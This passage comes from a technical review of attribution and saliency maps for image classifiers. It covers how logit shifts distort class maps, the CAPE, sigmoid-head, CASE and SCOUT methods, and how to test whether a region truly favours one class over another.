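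Shen and colleagues' experiments agreed with the proof. When they trained networks on more data, accuracy improved but epistemic uncertainty barely changed. They conclude that these networks work as detectors of unfamiliar images, which get less total evidence than familiar ones. Such a detector can be useful, but its output doesn't measure how much knowledge is missing. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues similarly argue in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) that the uncertainty values are relative rather than absolute.

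*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that the training gradients vanish where the evidence is zero, so the network stops learning from those images. A vacuity of 1 may therefore mean that an image was in the training set but the network failed to learn from it.

In one defence of the approach, Liu and colleagues accept that the uncertainty doesn't vanish with more data. They argue that vacuity reflects how widely the class probabilities could vary for a given image according to one trained network, and leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights. When they corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs with snow, noise and other effects, vacuity rose with the severity, as did two standard measures of this spread, while disagreement within an ensemble followed a different pattern. The match with the two measures is weak support, though, because all three depend on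 the same total strength.

In detection tests that used vacuity to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, their version scored 92.6 out of 100, compared with 79.1 for the original method and 85.0 for the best earlier variant. Against CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like the training images, it scored 85.4, slightly below the earlier variant's 87.7.

*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of how people click on search results, accepts the proofs that minimising these losses can concentrate all probability on a single point, but still uses evidential learning as a heuristic. An added term that rewards spread, together with early stopping, keeps the model from becoming completely certain.

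Shen and colleagues propose a way to restore the uncertainty about the network itself. They train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the range of their predictions. This network's epistemic uncertainty does shrink with more data, and it was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images, especially for CIFAR-100. It needs only one run per image, but the other networks have to be trained first. With such a network, high vacuity for a neutral region would be better evidence that the training data were insufficient. With an ordinary evidential network, it is safer to read high vacuity as a sign that the region looks unfamiliar, and to compare it only with that of other regions scored by the same network.

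## Putting the maps of different classes on one scale

Checking whether a snout supports "dog" more than "wolf" requires comparing values across two class maps. Most of the maps described so far don't allow this, because the usual display divides each map by its own maximum and the logits used to compute the maps contain a part that can take any value without affecting the prediction.

### Rescaled maps

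Suppose a dog's face scores 6 on the map for "dog" and 2 on the map for "wolf", while its chest scores 3 for "dog" and 2 for "wolf". The chest scores higher for "dog". Dividing each map by its own maximum gives the face 1 on both maps, but gives the chest 0.5 for "dog" and 1 for "wolf", so the chest now scores higher for "wolf".

Dividing every map by the same number, such as the highest score on any of them, preserves the order of their scores. In *CAPE*, Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024) accept this fix but note that the values still show only relative importance, not how much each region contributes to the prediction. A common divisor also does not fix the problem in the logits.

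### Shifting every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function $g(x)$ of the image to every logit. The softmax probabilities stay the same, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}} = p_c(x).$$

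Now measure a region's score by removal, $a_r(c) = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus r})$. After the shift it becomes

$$a'_r(c) = a_r(c) + G_r, \qquad G_r = g(x) - g(x_{\setminus r}).$$

The region's score changes by $G_r$ on every class map, and $G_r$ can be any number. For a snout, three classifiers with identical probabilities could give these scores:

| Shift $G_r$ | "Dog" | "Wolf" | "Cat" | "Dog" minus "wolf" |
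|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| −5 | −2 | −4 | −6 | +2 |

The snout is positive for "dog" in the top row, neutral in the middle one and negative in the bottom one. Narrow intervals don't help, since each score could be perfectly repeatable. But the difference between two classes is the same in every row, because the shift cancels:

$$a'_r(c) - a'_r(d) = a_r(c) + G_r - a_r(d) - G_r = a_r(c) - a_r(d).$$

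Gradients and class activation maps behave the same way. In a CAM network, adding a constant $\Delta$ to one feature map's weight in every class adds $\Delta$ times that feature map to every class map. In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) call the resulting brightening or dimming an "additive logit shift", and use "sign collapse" for a shift large enough to turn positive contributions negative.

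Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a standard ImageNet network, without changing its output probabilities. They summed the activations in the top left cell of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The altered network's Grad-CAM map for "soccer ball" highlighted the top left corner of the image instead of the ball, and the map for "maze" highlighted the same corner. Grad-CAM maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training wouldn't repair the network, because the added term has no effect on the training loss.

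Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, measured the effect on a grid of images from different classes. They made two equivalent final layers for one network and explained the class "bighorn" with the method of Bach and colleagues. The correct image received 65.7 per cent of the positive score with one layer and 11.9 per cent with the other.

### Shifts in ordinary networks

Both of these networks were deliberate constructions. An ordinary network may have a much smaller shift, but nothing in softmax training controls it. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) makes this point and reports that changing an image's brightness shifted the logits of a network trained to resist small malicious changes.

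Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that logit gradients nevertheless look sensible because a logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. Gradients became more structured when training strengthened this second role and less structured when training weakened it. If they are right, a clear outline of a dog on the "dog" map may reflect what dogs look like in general, including features they share with wolves.

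*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) reports that, in a classifier of 200 bird species, subtracting the average map of all the other classes from a class's own Grad-CAM map barely changed it. This suggests that any shift common to all 200 classes was small, since a large one would have shown up in that average. Yet the maps for the two most probable species still looked much alike, which suggests that those two species shared real evidence.

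### Explaining the probability

Weight of evidence is immune to logit shifts because it depends only on probabilities. Gradient methods can get the same protection by starting from the log-odds of the class instead of its logit. If $\phi_r(c)$ is region $r$'s score from the logit of class $c$, and the method is linear in the gradient, the score from the log-odds is

$$\phi_r(c) - \sum_{d\neq c} \alpha_d\, \phi_r(d), \qquad \alpha_d = \frac{p_d}{1-p_c}.$$

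This subtracts a weighted average of the other classes' maps, with larger weights for more probable classes. The weights add up to one, so any shift shared by all the maps cancels. Starting from the probability itself gives the same map multiplied by $p_c(1-p_c)$. This factor matters with a fixed cut-off, because it falls from 0.25 at a class probability of 0.5 to about 0.001 at 0.999, so a very confident prediction could make the whole mask neutral.

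Wang and Wang proposed this weighted contrast in 2022, and Eriksson and colleagues repeated their tests on the bird classifier. They chose images where the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. They then kept only the positive or only the negative regions of a Grad-CAM map, blurred the rest, and recorded how the classifier divided its probability between the top two species. The second species started with a share of 0.29:

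| Regions of the second species' map left visible | Map from the logit | Map from the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Positive regions | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Negative regions | 0.40 | 0.20 |

When the map came from the logit, the regions marked as evidence against the species raised its share. Part of that rise may come from the blurring, since removing evidence tends to push two classes towards an even split. The map from the probability moved the share in the right direction both times.

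The negative areas were much larger in the reproduction than in the original paper, and a modified version of FullGrad produced maps that were negative everywhere. Cancelling the shift therefore does not guarantee that zero is a sensible neutral point for every attribution method.

### Scores that sum to zero

Scores for softmax probabilities have a limit of their own. Removing a region can only move probability from some classes to others, so its effects must cancel:

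$$\sum_c \big[p_c(x) - p_c(x_{\setminus r})\big] = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

The same holds for any linear attribution method, meaning one where the attribution of a sum equals the sum of the attributions. Shapley values have this property. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, a study of financial text, use it to show that a word's attribution to the difference between two class probabilities equals the difference between its two attributions. Applying it to the sum of all the probabilities gives

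$$\sum_c \phi_r(p_c) = \phi_r\Big(\sum_c p_c\Big) = \phi_r(1) = 0,$$

where $\phi_r(p_c)$ is now the region's attribution to the probability of class $c$. The last step holds because the total is always 1, whichever regions are visible, and a region that never changes the output gets a Shapley value of zero.

A region that scores +0.30 for "dog" must therefore total −0.30 across the other classes. With three classes the losses are easy to see, for instance −0.25 for "wolf" and −0.05 for "cat". With 1,000 classes and an even spread, each of the other 999 loses only about 0.0003, so any reasonable cut-off on probabilities makes the region neutral for all of them simply because there are so many classes.

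The same region can get a different mark on a log-odds scale. Suppose the region raises the probability of "dog" from 0.30 to 0.60, and the probability of each of the other 999 classes falls from about 0.0007 to 0.0004. The weight of evidence is then +1.8 bits for "dog" and −0.8 bits for each other class. With a cut-off of half a bit, the region counts against all 999 other classes, but with a cut-off of one bit, it is neutral for all of them. Anyone comparing maps across classes therefore has to state both the scale and the cut-off.

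The losses may be uneven. When two classes share most of the probability, a gain for one is nearly equal to the loss for the other. This fits the result from Eriksson and colleagues, who found almost complementary maps for the top two bird classes.

An attribution rule that treats all classes together might avoid the constraint, but it would have to give up at least one of the standard Shapley axioms. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* that a rule satisfying all of these axioms for several outputs must handle each output separately. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) starts from the mismatch between Shapley values, which explain a single number, and a multi-class prediction, which is a whole distribution.

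The probabilities from independent sigmoid outputs need not sum to one, so a pointed ear can raise the probabilities of "dog", "wolf" and "fox" at once. Adding the same amount to every logit also changes these probabilities, so they determine the value of each logit.

### CAPE

Chowdhury and colleagues keep the softmax but change when the network applies it. An ordinary CAM network averages the evidence over all cells and then applies softmax. Because softmax is not linear, the final probability cannot be divided exactly among the cells. Their method, CAPE ("CAM as a Probabilistic Ensemble"), applies softmax in each cell and then takes a weighted average of the results.

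Let $m^c_{ij}$ be the CAM value for class $c$ in cell $(i,j)$ plus the class's bias term, and let $\bar m_{ij}$ be the average of these values over all classes. The cell's contribution to the class is

$$P^c_{ij} = \frac{e^{m^c_{ij}}}{\sum_d e^{m^d_{ij}}}\cdot\frac{e^{\bar m_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{\bar m_{i'j'}}}.$$

The left-hand fraction divides the cell's contribution among the classes. The right-hand fraction is the cell's weight, and the weights of all cells in the image add up to one. Adding a class's contributions over all cells gives exactly its predicted probability.

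For example, suppose an image has two cells, a face and a background. The face has a weight of 0.7, and its votes are 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "wolf". The background has a weight of 0.3, and its votes are 0.3 for "dog" and 0.7 for "wolf". The face therefore contributes 0.56 to "dog" and 0.14 to "wolf", and the background contributes 0.09 and 0.21. The totals are 0.65 for "dog" and 0.35 for "wolf". The face contributes +0.42 to the 0.30 gap between the classes, and the background contributes −0.12.

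Chowdhury and colleagues show such a comparison for a photograph of a Siberian husky, a breed that looks much like the Alaskan malamute. The ordinary CAM maps for the two breeds highlight similar areas. The CAPE classifier gives "husky" 12.8 per cent and "malamute" 10.9 per cent. Subtracting the two CAPE maps divides this gap of 1.9 percentage points among 49 cells, whose positive and negative contributions are each much larger in total than the gap but mostly cancel out. The strongest cell for "husky" contributes +2.3 points and the strongest for "malamute" −1.9. The five strongest cells on each side together account for 1.1 points, or 58 per cent of the gap, and the ten strongest on each side for 84 per cent.

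A single CAPE map can't mark regions as negative, because every contribution is positive. Cells with strong evidence against "husky" and cells with little weight both get values close to zero. Negative values appear only after subtracting another class's map.

The logit problem also partly persists in the cell weights. Adding the same amount to every class's score in one cell raises that cell's weight without changing how the cell is divided between classes. Two ordinary classifiers with identical predictions could therefore produce different maps, and even different predictions, if their final layers were reused unchanged in CAPE.

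### What CAPE costs

Chowdhury and colleagues can fit a CAPE layer to a finished network by training it to imitate the network's probabilities, or train it from the beginning alongside the ordinary layer. They tested both on ImageNet, on 200 bird species and on white blood cells from healthy people and people with a type of leukaemia. The ImageNet results for fitted layers on a ResNet-50 network were:

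| Measure | CAM | CAPE | μ-CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop (lower is better) | 12.6 | 17.5 | 12.7 |
| Increase in confidence (higher is better) | 41.9 | 45.2 | 43.9 |
| Drop after deletion (higher is better) | 49.2 | 59.7 | 55.9 |
| Combined score, ADCC (higher is better) | 73.4 | 69.1 | 74.3 |
| Overlap of the top two classes' maps (lower is better) | 84.4 | 11.0 | 70.3 |

The average drop is the percentage of the class probability lost after multiplying the image by its map, which darkens everything the map leaves out. The increase in confidence is the share of images where the multiplication raises the probability. The deletion test darkens the highlighted areas instead. ADCC combines the average drop with measures of how stable and compact the map is.

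CAPE scores worse on average drop because it highlights what separates a husky from a malamute and leaves out the body features they share. Maps that keep the whole dog visible do better on this measure, so CAPE's worse score is partly a result of its maps being more specific. On the blood cells, however, CAPE was worse on all five measures. Its average drop was 27.9, against 17.4 for CAM, and its score after deletion fell from 54.8 to 39.9. Training from scratch made the average drop on ImageNet much worse, at 34.7.

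μ-CAPE uses the same classifier but displays $m^c_{ij} + \bar m_{ij}$ with negative values set to zero, which brings back the shared areas. It recovers most of the standard scores, but its values no longer add up to the prediction.

Accuracy also falls. With a fitted layer, it went from 76.1 to 74.4 per cent on ImageNet, from 83.3 to 82.1 per cent on birds and from 90.5 to 90.3 per cent on blood cells. The probabilities become much softer. For one photograph, the probability of "German shepherd" dropped from 73.9 to 32.9 per cent.

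### A yes-or-no output for every class

Oh and Noh keep the original softmax classifier for predictions and add a separate set of sigmoid outputs for the maps. They copy the structure of the network's final layers, give the copy new random weights, and train only those weights.

Each image is a positive example for one class and a negative example for all the others, which on ImageNet means 1 against 999. The loss compensates for this. For an image of class $y$, with $C$ classes and sigmoid outputs $s_k$, it is

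$$\mathcal{L} = -\Big[\big(1-\tfrac{1}{C}\big)\log s_y + \tfrac{1}{C}\sum_{k\ne y}\log(1-s_k)\Big].$$

This weighting has a useful consequence for a three-state mask. If $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ for an image, the output that minimises the expected loss satisfies

$$\ln\frac{s_k}{1-s_k} = \ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} + \ln(C-1).$$

The logit is therefore zero exactly when $p_k = 1/C$, the base rate for equally common classes. An ideally trained sigmoid logit measures the total evidence for a class relative to the correct neutral point. A CAM map divides that total, apart from the bias term, among the cells.

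The weighting was also necessary in practice. Oh and Noh measured how often the classifier predicted the right class and a box drawn from the map overlapped the object by at least half. For Grad-CAM on the VGG-16 network, both happened 44.7 per cent of the time with the weighting and 9.3 per cent without it.

They tested five CAM methods on two networks, using 200 bird species and 196 car models. The average drop improved in 17 of the 20 comparisons, often by a large amount. Some of the results, with the original value before the arrow and the sigmoid value after it, were:

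| Network and method | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CAM | 44.2 → 13.9 | 48.9 → 3.8 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 46.4 → 19.1 | 29.5 → 3.7 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 38.9 → 35.7 | 56.1 → 10.0 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ | 31.1 → 34.0 | 39.6 → 9.5 |
| VGG-16, Layer-CAM | 37.2 → 41.6 | 47.5 → 10.5 |
| VGG-16, CAM | 45.4 → 37.2 | 31.5 → 43.6 |

The largest setback was for plain CAM on cars, where the drop rose by 12 percentage points. Oh and Noh mention the smaller setbacks for Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM but not this one, and describe the overall improvement as free of trade-offs.

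On ImageNet, the sigmoid outputs helped plain CAM locate objects on all three networks tested, though on VGG-16 the gain was only 0.01 points. Grad-CAM improved from 37.0 to 44.7 per cent on VGG-16 but got slightly worse on ResNet-50 (from 41.1 to 40.3) and InceptionV3 (from 34.6 to 33.7). The extra layers made each map 14 to 19 per cent slower to produce.

The maps that Oh and Noh display still contain no negative evidence, because their procedure sets all negative weights to zero after training restores the sign of each feature map's weight. When they kept the negative weights, the localisation score for CAM on ResNet-50 fell from 49.4 to 39.8 per cent. As with the ReLU in Grad-CAM, dropping negative values helps to locate objects. The negative weights could nonetheless be correct, because a feature that counts against a class can lie on the object. The published results don't test whether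 the negative regions would be correct.

### Which classifier does the map explain?

In Oh and Noh's system, the softmax layers make the prediction and the sigmoid layers produce the map. Both use the same features, but with different weights. Suppose the softmax layers give a grass feature the same weight for every class, so it never affects the prediction, while the sigmoid layers give it a positive weight for "dog" because dogs usually appear with grass. The map would then mark the grass as positive for "dog", even though covering it would not change the prediction.

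Gairola and colleagues trained softmax and sigmoid final layers on identical, frozen features and compared the maps on grids of images. For a network pretrained with DINO, which learns from unlabelled pictures, the share of positive score on the correct image rose from 52 per cent with softmax to 92 per cent with sigmoid. For CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions, it rose from 19 to 51 per cent. Grad-CAM on ordinary networks did not improve consistently. A single new layer can change a map more than a different pretraining method does, so it is hard to defend the new layer's map as an explanation of the old layer's decision.

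Gairola and colleagues avoid the mismatch by using the sigmoid layer for the prediction as well. Accuracy changed little on three vision transformers, from 73.2 to 72.8 per cent, from 77.2 to 77.6 and from 76.3 to 75.1. If retraining is possible, replacing the classifier this way is cleaner than attaching a second one to explain it.

Chowdhury and colleagues found that CAPE's predictions differ from the original classifier's too often to ignore, and they say that CAPE should not be used to explain the original. For the husky photograph, for example, the original classifier gave "husky" 36.9 per cent and "malamute" 14.7, a gap of 22 points, whereas the CAPE maps divide up a gap of 1.9 points.

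Comparing two classes requires no retraining. The difference between their logit maps and the log-odds contrast both stay the same when every class's logits shift by the same amount, and both describe the classifier in use. The retrained layers can score one class independently of the other classes, which these contrasts can't do. To check whether such a score applies to the original classifier, one can cover the region and run that classifier again.

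### How often the maps stay the same

Even with a valid common scale, comparing classes is pointless if the attribution method returns nearly the same map for each. *CASE* (Williamson, Dwyer and Ji, 2025) tests for this. For each image, it maps the most probable class and the runner-up, then measures the overlap between the top 5 per cent of pixels on each map. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50 per cent. This is lenient, since two random selections of that size would overlap by about 5 per cent.

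They sampled 1,000 ImageNet validation images, kept those that the network classified correctly, and tested five existing methods on four networks:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Layer-CAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |

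Ten of the 20 combinations failed, meaning that the test didn't establish an overlap below one half. But nine of the ten had a reported p-value of 1, which suggests a typical overlap well above one half.

The results depended on which layer supplied the map. All five methods passed on DenseNet's final convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 feature maps were active per class on average. When Williamson and colleagues switched to the normalisation layer just after it, where nearly all were active, every method except Score-CAM failed. The choice of layer can therefore determine whether a network appears to distinguish its classes, and most displays don't label the layer used.

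A high overlap is not always an error, because the top two classes are often closely related. If they are green lizard and American chameleon, for example, the animal's head may be the best evidence for both. The test also compares only the brightest pixels, so two maps could share all of them and still differ in the size of their scores or in which regions are negative.

Williamson and colleagues' own method, also called CASE, passed on all four networks. It starts from the gradient $\gamma_u$ of the target class and the average gradient $\bar\gamma$ of the classes that the network most often confuses with it, and removes the part they have in common:

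$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \lambda\bar\gamma, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\langle\gamma_u,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}.$$

CASE's more distinct maps did not highlight more influential regions. On DenseNet and ResNet, hiding the top pixels lowered the model's confidence about as much for CASE as for the other methods. On VGG, hiding CASE's top pixels lowered confidence by 0.132 on average, significantly less than hiding those chosen by Layer-CAM (0.154) or Score-CAM (0.147).

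CASE has two drawbacks for a three-state mask. It sets negative values to zero at the end, and it does not fully remove logit shifts. A shift adds the same gradient to $\gamma_u$ and $\bar\gamma$, and the added terms cancel only if $\lambda$ equals 1, as in a plain subtraction. With any other $\lambda$, part of the shift stays in the map and can change a region's sign.

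## Reading a region that is positive for one class and neutral for others

When the maps for two classes share a scale, every region has a pair of labels, for instance certain-positive for "dog" and neutral for "wolf". Each pair suggests something about the region, and most pairs need a further check:

| "Dog" | "Wolf" | What the pair suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | neutral | The region distinguishes dogs from wolves | Whether the two scores clearly differ |
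| positive | positive | Dogs and wolves share the feature | Whether it favours one of them |
| positive | negative | The region distinguishes dogs from wolves | Nothing beyond the two labels |
| neutral | neutral | The region doesn't help to choose | Why it is neutral, and whether the scores differ |

A collar might raise the score for "dog" without changing the score for "wolf", which favors "dog" over "wolf". A snout that raises both scores rules out "teapot" but may not help distinguish between dog and wolf.

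A region that is positive for one class and neutral for others shows what the classifier uses to distinguish that class, which may not be part of the object. In *What You See is What You Classify*, the mask for "train" includes the tracks, probably because most training pictures of trains show them. The conclusion also applies only to the picture being explained. If the ears already supply all the evidence for "wolf", removing the snout doesn't change the score for "wolf", so the snout is neutral for that class even though wolves have the same snout.

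### Different labels, similar scores

Suppose a region scores 1.1 for "dog" and 0.8 for "wolf", each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Within two standard deviations, the interval for "dog" runs from 0.1 to 2.1 and the interval for "wolf" from −0.2 to 1.8. With no minimum effect size, the region is certain-positive for "dog" and neutral for "wolf". But the scores differ by only 0.3, and whether that difference is reliable depends on how the two scores vary together. If $\rho$ is their correlation, the standard deviation of the difference is

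$$s_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B}.$$

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.71 and the interval for the difference runs from −1.1 to 1.7, so the region may well favour "wolf". If the errors have a correlation of 0.98, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.5, so the region clearly favours "dog", even though its two labels are the same as in the independent case.

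This is a well-known statistical mistake. In *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, Gelman and Stern (2006) distinguish it from the familiar complaint that any cut-off is arbitrary. Even a large change in significance can reflect a difference well within the noise. A later post on Gelman's blog, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), compares a p-value of 0.005, usually taken as very strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which almost everyone ignores. The estimates behind them lie 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical, independent experiments, they differ by only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference, which gives a p-value of 0.28.

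The mistake is common among professionals. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviewed 513 articles in five leading journals and found 78 that tested the difference between two effects correctly and 79 that compared significance levels instead.

The remedy is to subtract the scores within each run and compute the interval from those differences. Five networks might give these scores for one region:

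| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| "Wolf" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The scores for each class vary by more than a factor of four, but in every network the "dog" score exceeds the "wolf" score by a similar amount. Subtracting scores from different networks would hide this, since the "dog" score of network 1 minus the "wolf" score of network 5 is −1.1, and the reverse combination gives +1.6. For removal methods, comparing the classes within each network takes almost no extra computation, because one run of a classifier returns the scores of all classes. The comparison should use the same networks, and the same random patches in the hidden region, for both classes.

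High correlations are plausible when the scores come from logits. A network that relies heavily on snouts will give the snout a high score for both "dog" and "wolf", and any shift common to all logits moves both scores together. With softmax probabilities, the correlation can be negative, because raising the probability of "dog" often lowers that of "wolf". At a correlation of −0.98, the standard deviation of the difference in the example would be 1.0, which is larger than with independent errors.

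Of the four patterns, only positive-and-negative guarantees a clear difference. If one average is more than two standard deviations above zero and the other is more than two below, the gap between them is more than twice the sum of their standard deviations. The standard deviation of the difference is at most that sum, so the gap is more than two standard deviations of the difference, whatever the correlation.

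A region with the same mark for both classes can still favour one of them. A region that scores 5 for "dog" and 2 for "wolf", with the same deviations of 0.5, is positive for both but strongly favours "dog". A region that scores +0.8 for "dog" and −0.8 for "wolf" is neutral for both. If the errors are independent, the difference of 1.6 has an interval from 0.2 to 3.0, so this region separates the classes better than the positive-and-neutral region above.

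### What to subtract

Even without noise, a region can be positive for one class and neutral for another without helping to distinguish them. Suppose that a region raises the probability of "dog" from 0.30 to 0.60 and that of "wolf" from 0.15 to 0.30, and lowers the probability of all other classes. "Dog" is twice as probable as "wolf" with or without the region, so the region does nothing to separate them. But its weight of evidence is +1.8 bits for "dog" and +1.3 bits for "wolf", so with a cut-off of 1.5 bits it would be positive for "dog" and neutral for "wolf".

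The change in the odds between the two classes avoids this:

$$D_r(A,B) = \log_2\frac{p_A(x)}{p_B(x)} - \log_2\frac{p_A(x_{\setminus r})}{p_B(x_{\setminus r})}.$$

In the example, $D_r$ is zero. For a softmax classifier, it equals the difference between the region's two logit scores, divided by the natural logarithm of 2. Applying the labelling rule to $D_r$ gives a discriminant map with three states: regions that favour dog over wolf, regions that favour wolf over dog, and regions where neither is established.

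A discriminant map can't replace the two class maps, because $D_r$ doesn't show whether a region supports both classes or counts against both. A region that makes "dog" eight times as probable and "wolf" twice as probable has a $D_r$ of 2 bits, and so does a region that halves the probability of "dog" and divides that of "wolf" by eight.

### Pointwise and contrastive questions

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort attribution maps by the question that each one answers. A pointwise map explains why the classifier chose a class, and a contrastive map explains why it chose that class rather than another. Either type can concern a single class or a group of classes, which gives several questions about a photograph of a husky:

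| Question | Score to explain |
|---|---|
| Why husky? | husky |
| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | husky − shih-tzu |
| Why husky and not another dog? | husky − sum of the other dogs |
| Why dog? | sum of all dogs |
| Why dog and not cat? | sum of all dogs − sum of all cats |

Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. A viewer who doesn't know which class or comparison a map explains can easily misread it. Two pointwise masks side by side, one for "husky" and one for "shih-tzu", still explain each class separately.

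Most attribution methods can explain a difference between scores as easily as a single score. For Grad-CAM, Elisha and colleagues take the gradient of $S_A - S_B$ and leave out the final ReLU, because negative values matter in a comparison. The rest of the calculation is linear, so the result equals the map for A minus the map for B, both without the ReLU. Subtracting two finished Grad-CAM maps can give a different result, because the ReLU has already set negative values to zero. If a ball scores −4 for "dog" and −1 for "wolf", the true difference is −3, but the finished maps give 0.

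Their formula for comparing a class with a group subtracts the sum of the group's scores, so if the scores are logits, as in their contrastive Grad-CAM, a shift common to all classes no longer cancels. For example, a region that scores 3 for "husky" and 1 for each of two other breeds gets 3 − (1 + 1) = +1. Adding 2 to every score changes the result to 5 − (3 + 3) = −1, although the classifier's probabilities stay the same. Subtracting the average of the other breeds' scores instead of their sum gives +2 in both cases.

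To test contrastive maps, Elisha and colleagues took the most probable class A and the runner-up B from the same group, and mapped the evidence for B over A. They then blacked out the top 10 to 90 per cent of that map in steps and recorded A's probability minus B's. If the map is right, hiding the evidence for B should leave A much more probable than B. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the scores were 25.1 for Iterated Integrated Attributions, which three of the paper's four authors helped to develop, 22.6 for Grad-CAM, 15.9 for SHAP and 13.5 for Integrated Gradients.

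The scores can rank methods on the same images, but they include the lead A had before anything was hidden. They are also not on the same scale as the group scores, because the group measure counts changes from the original probabilities and halves them. This weakens Elisha and colleagues' inference, based on group scores of only about 5, that contrasting a class with its whole group is harder than contrasting it with one rival.

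### SCOUT

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, built a discriminant map by multiplication instead of subtraction. They wanted regions that are informative about the predicted class A, uninformative about a chosen counter-class B, and easy for the classifier. If $a^A$, $a^B$ and $a^s$ are the attribution maps for the probability of A, the probability of B and a confidence score, the map is

$$d_{ij} = a^A_{ij}\cdot\big(\max a^B - a^B_{ij}\big)\cdot a^s_{ij}.$$

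The middle factor inverts B's map, so it is large where B's attribution is low. The product is high only where all three factors are high, which gives a sharper map than any of them alone. To show the contrast in both classes, SCOUT also swaps their roles and highlights the matching region in a random picture of class B. For a Laysan albatross and a sooty albatross, it highlighted the throat and bill in both pictures. The Laysan has a white throat and a yellow bill, while both are black on the sooty.

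"Low for B" mixes neutral with negative. The later version of the method rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, and the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the scores on the maps for "dog" and "wolf" both run from −4 to +4, so that a score of zero becomes 0.5. Leaving the confidence factor aside, the products are:

| "Dog" | "Wolf" | Product |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | −4 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| +4 | 0 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
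| 0 | −4 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| +4 | +4 | 1 × 0 = 0 |

Multiplying the class maps for "dog" and "wolf" gives zero both for a region that supports "dog" and has no effect on "wolf" and for one that has no effect on "dog" and counts against "wolf". If the maps come from Grad-CAM, whose ReLU sets negative scores to zero, regions that are neutral for "wolf" also become identical to regions that count against it. A three-state mask therefore can't be recovered from the product and needs the signed class maps.

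The three factors also overlap more than is apparent from the formula. Wang and Vasconcelos tried the highest class probability as one of their confidence scores. When A is the predicted class, this score is A's probability, so its attribution map is the same as A's. With only two classes, B's probability is one minus A's, so inverting B's rescaled map also gives A's map. The product is then A's map cubed, which ranks regions in the same order as A's map. SCOUT can add information to A's map only when other classes have some of the probability or when the confidence score comes from another source.

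The best results came from the "easiness" score, which is the output of a separate network, trained jointly with the classifier, that predicts how hard an image is to classify. A map that includes this score therefore partly explains the separate network rather than the classifier. With any of the confidence scores, the discriminant maps located distinguishing bird parts better than ordinary class maps did, and the gain was larger when the two species looked alike.

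### How SCOUT performed

The main benchmark used photographs of 200 bird species with up to 15 annotated parts, such as the beak, crown and throat. The correct answers were parts whose recorded features, such as colour and shape, differ between the two species. Wang and Vasconcelos simulated beginners by choosing the counter-class at random, and advanced users by using a smaller network's prediction, which tends to be a similar species.

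They compared SCOUT with an earlier method by Goyal and colleagues, which searches for patches in a picture of class B that would change the prediction when swapped into the original. Each method could highlight one cell of the network's last feature map. Each entry gives the earlier method before the arrow and SCOUT after it:

| Network and user | Recall | Precision | Same parts in both pictures |
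|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, beginner | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.76 → 0.84 | 0.13 → 0.15 |
| VGG-16, advanced | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.56 → 0.64 | 0.09 → 0.14 |
| ResNet-50, beginner | 0.03 → 0.09 | 0.77 → 0.81 | 0.18 → 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, advanced | 0.12 → 0.16 | 0.57 → 0.60 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

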